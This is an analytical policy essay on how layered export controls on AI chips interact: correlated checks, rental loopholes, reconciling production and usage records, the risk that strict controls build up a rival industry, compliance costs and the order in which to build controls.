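Suppose an exporter checks the buyer of a chip, and a server maker checks the same buyer again before delivery. Each check misses 20 per cent of forbidden buyers. If the checks are independent, a buyer who has fooled the exporter is no more likely than any other to fool the server maker, and the share that gets past both is:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent

But if both firms look up owners in the same company registry, a shell company that fools one will almost certainly fool the other. Nearly 20 per cent of forbidden buyers then get through, because the second check catches almost none of those the first one missed.

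Most real cases are somewhere in between. In the table, some forbidden buyers have a shell company that gets past every check, and the checks are independent for the rest. A single check misses 20 per cent of forbidden buyers in every row.

| Forbidden buyers with such a shell company | Get past one check | Get past two | Get past three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
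| 10% | 20% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a tenth of forbidden buyers have such a company, a third check of the same kind catches only one more buyer in a hundred. A check that relies on different evidence would catch more. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, dummy servers with copied labels fooled inspectors, and would probably have fooled a second team that read the same labels. The dummies could not have passed a check that required them to sign a random number with the missing chips' keys.

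Baker and colleagues describe their six approaches to treaty verification as "largely independent". That claim is convincing for approaches that use different kinds of evidence, since a flaw in a chip's firmware would not affect a separate device that records network traffic. It is less convincing for whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, because a government could defeat both by picking loyal employees who lie well. If each approach missed half of all violations, six independent ones would miss 1.6 per cent. If they overlapped enough to be worth only three independent ones, they would miss 12.5 per cent.

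### Buying or renting

Multiplying the miss rates works only when every attempt has to pass all the controls. A company that wants computing power can either buy chips or rent them, and each route has its own controls.

Suppose 4 per cent of forbidden companies that try to buy chips succeed, compared with 60 per cent of those that try to rent. Companies that know this will rent, and about 60 per cent of them will succeed. A third independent check on purchases would cut the 4 per cent to 0.8 per cent but barely change the total number of companies that get through. A better check on rentals that cut the 60 per cent to 30 per cent would nearly halve that total.

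Until the November 2026 rule, US policy had a weakness because it controlled chip sales but not large foreign rentals. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) write in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that leading Chinese AI companies used the cloud to access billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips.

Controls on other routes can still matter when one route is weak, because a violator may have practical reasons to take a riskier one. Baker and colleagues, who also judge treaties by their weakest route, point out that this approach assumes violators have no such reasons. A military laboratory, for example, might smuggle chips even when renting is easier, because it does not want a foreign provider to have its billing records.

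An evader can also combine owning and renting. If a law allowed anyone to own up to 1,000 chips and rent up to 1,000 without a licence, a company could assemble nearly 2,000. Baker and colleagues suggest building in a buffer, for example by halving each limit. This would keep the total to 1,000, but it would also require harmless companies that own or rent 600 chips to get a licence.

Chatham House's three controls mostly apply to different routes to a powerful model. Someone can train a model, use one that a company hosts, or download one. Limits on queries affect only hosted models. A laboratory that trains in China on its own chips does not need a foreign cloud provider, and someone who downloads a finished model avoids all three controls. Some users must pass more than one control, such as a developer who rents foreign chips for a training run above a threshold. For most others, the proposal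 is better understood as a way to cover more routes.

Chatham House also warns that if countries act alone, evaders will use the gaps between their rules. A customer who can choose between a strict country and a lax one again has two parallel routes and can take the easier one.

Closing one route to compute can also push users towards others that nobody audits. To limit this, Gomes suggests subsidising monitored cloud access. That would keep many ordinary users where a provider can see them, though Gomes accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would still go elsewhere.

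### Matching production to use

Controls at different layers can also reinforce one another if chipmakers and data centres share records. A chipmaker knows how many chips should exist, and data centres know which chips they have and who uses them. Comparing these records can reveal missing chips, which neither set is enough to show alone.

Suppose a chipmaker has sold a million chips. Data centres report 930,000 in use and 25,000 in storage, and owners have proved that they destroyed another 20,000. That leaves 25,000 chips unaccounted for, more than enough to finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in six months if they are H100s. If the records include serial numbers, officials can also see who last had each missing chip.

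Data-centre records can also help to explain a failed location check. CSIS notes that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip's failure to respond is not good evidence that it has been diverted. If the owner's inventory lists the chip as a spare in a particular storeroom, an inspector can look for it there.

Comparing a chip supplier's records with a data centre's works only if the two sets of records come from different evidence. If the data centre copies its chip count from the supplier's invoice, the totals will agree even if half the chips went somewhere else. Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to check the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction.

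Some controls depend on others to work. Chips that refuse forbidden work would make a hidden data centre useless for cheating, but only if every chip in it has this feature. Baker and colleagues point out that this requires first finding the factories that make chips, and perhaps the older clusters too. If the search misses a factory, that factory could supply chips without the feature, and the controls on other chips would not prevent their use.

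### When strict rules build up a rival

In Yoon and colleagues' game-theoretic model, which describes mathematically how each side's best choice depends on the other's, very strict export controls can backfire because a country that cannot buy or rent foreign chips can try to make its own. According to Ansari, controls worked best in the model when governments calibrated enforcement carefully and regulated firms could manage the cost of complying.

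A simplified example, not Yoon and colleagues' own model, shows the kind of assumption behind such a result. Without controls, a country imports 100 units of computing power a year and makes 10. Its own industry grows when controls block imports. A complete ban eventually adds 40 units of domestic output if the industry responds weakly and 120 if it responds strongly. In both cases the growth is proportional to the square of the share of imports blocked, so mild controls cause little growth.

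| Share of imports blocked | Country's total, weak response | Country's total, strong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 | 110 |
| 25% | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| 50% | 70 | 90 |
| 75% | 57.5 | 102.5 |
| 100% | 50 | 130 |

The strictest control works best if the rival's own industry responds weakly, but if it responds strongly, the best choice is to block about 40 per cent of imports. A complete ban would then leave the rival with more computing power than no control at all. The response is that strong only if the industry can more than replace everything the country used to import.

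China was far from that in 2026, when Huawei's output was less than a fifth of what Chinese companies might have bought in an open market. The response takes years, so a government that cares mainly about the next two years has reason to choose stricter controls than one that cares about the next fifteen.

Other models start from different assumptions. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China’s Head* uses a leader-follower game, in which one side moves and the other responds, and treats strictness as a sliding scale instead of a choice between "lenient" and "strict". It is more favourable to strict controls, because the United States can use its lead in semiconductors to force difficult trade-offs on China. In *Export Controls Game* (Yea, 2024), both countries use export controls, as China does when it restricts raw materials, so the model includes retaliation as another drawback of strictness.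 None of these models can predict how strongly a particular industry will respond.

The best evidence on that comes from a 2007 US rule restricting exports to China of certain products with both civilian and military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories but dropped 18. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

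The affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent from their earlier average. Their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost imports. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1 per cent and their patent applications by 41.3 per cent. Among Chinese companies that supplied such products to the affected firms, patent applications related to the restricted products more than quadrupled.

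This is good evidence that controls encourage innovation in the target country, but patents don't measure output. A firm can file many lithography patents without being able to build an EUV machine, and most of the 2007 products were presumably easier to copy than an EUV machine is.

In this case, controls at different layers reinforce each other. A ban on chip sales gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how many chips Huawei can sell them. The controls on machines keep China closer to the weak response as long as Chinese toolmakers cannot supply the machines themselves.

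### What extra layers cost

For location checks alone, CSIS lists export compliance procedures, audits, plans for handling incidents, and coordination between legal, engineering and sales teams. Controls can also hurt business they do not forbid. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024. When the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014, the affected firms also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

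When controls apply at several layers, an exporter, a server maker and a data centre may all investigate the same Malaysian company. Having one of them investigate and share the result would be cheaper, but all three would then rely on any mistake it made. They could instead share basic ownership records and each add information the others cannot easily get, such as proof of delivery from the server maker and usage data from the data centre.

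The cost of controls also affects how long they last. Bloomfield and Gordon describe export controls as a tax on the companies the United States relies on for its technological lead. They cite Federal Reserve research that found chip controls had reduced American companies' market value by more than $150 billion. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65 per cent of American research and development, so technology companies had good reason not to anger it. By 2024 its share had fallen to 19 per cent. Chinese customers, meanwhile, provided more than a fifth of sales at companies such as Nvidia and Intel in 2022.

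Bloomfield and Gordon think this is why US policy swings between strict and lax, which lets Chinese companies stock up in the lax periods. It also means that one successful lobbying campaign or change of president can undo controls at several layers at once. Bloomfield and Gordon suggest tax credits for the industries that lose sales. These might win over Nvidia, but they would do little for a data-centre owner in Malaysia who pays no American tax.

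### Too many leads for too few officials

Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* reports that, according to oversight assessments, enforcement capacity has not grown in proportion to the controls. Extra layers can worsen this shortfall by producing more leads than anyone can follow up, but they can also reduce it if officials can see the results from all the layers together.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 customers are evaders, and a check flags 80 per cent of the evaders and 2 per cent of the honest customers. It therefore flags 80 evaders and 198 honest customers. If officials have time for 70 investigations and choose them at random from the flagged customers, they will find about 20 evaders. If a second, independent check has the same error rates, both checks will flag about 68 customers, 64 of them evaders. The officials can investigate all 68 and find about three times as many evaders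 as they would with one check.

Flags from several layers reinforce one another only if somebody combines them, which is difficult when an exporter reports to BIS and a data centre keeps its records to itself. The false alarms must also be independent, but an honest company with a complicated ownership structure might fail every check for the same reason.

Another risk is that each firm relies on the others to do the checking. A server maker may check customers less carefully if it expects the data centre to catch bad ones, while the data centre may assume that the server maker has already checked. If each then misses 45 per cent of evaders, independently of the other, together they miss about 20 per cent, no better than a single careful check that misses 20 per cent.

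Clear reporting duties would make it easier to assign blame. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider or its government should normally detect a violation before international inspectors do, and should have to report it. Suspicion would then fall on the customer alone if the provider reported the violation, and on both if it stayed silent. Suspecting the provider seems fair when it could have seen the violation, but a provider that supplied computing power for only a small part of a split training run might have had nothing to report.

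Adding too many controls can make them harder to enforce. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Lind and Mastanduno conclude in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) that such a system tends to expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages members to defect. CoCom had unusually good conditions for cooperation but still suffered from mistrust and violations. When the United States responded by extending its own controls to allied companies, it caused political crises in its alliances. A narrower set of controls that Japan and the Netherlands are willing to enforce may therefore stop more chips than a broader set that they resent.

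### Which layer to build first

Governments cannot build every layer of controls at once, and some will take years. They should start recording chip production early because the records are hard to reconstruct later. Ansari wants countries to start agreeing now on standards for chip registries, customer checks and hardware security, even though the more ambitious mechanisms are not ready.

Governments also need to find the easiest way forbidden companies can still get compute, and block it with existing tools. If these companies can rent chips without anyone asking who they are, customer checks at data centres will achieve more than making new chips harder to tamper with.

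Mechanisms inside chips need testing before governments require them. Hardware flaws usually cannot be fixed after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari warns that laws requiring mechanisms nobody has built will be unenforceable and damage regulators' credibility, and wants governments to fund the research first.

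A control that takes years to build may also face far more potential evaders than one that starts now. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the number of actors with a reason to acquire an AI capability grows as the capability gets cheaper. If better algorithms cut the necessary compute by two-thirds a year, as the estimates cited by Seferis and Fist suggest, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $1.2 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper.

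An old control has to stay in place while the new one is being developed. The United States scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule eighteen months before it restricted large foreign rentals, and Bloomfield and Gordon think that scrapping the rule helped Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips.
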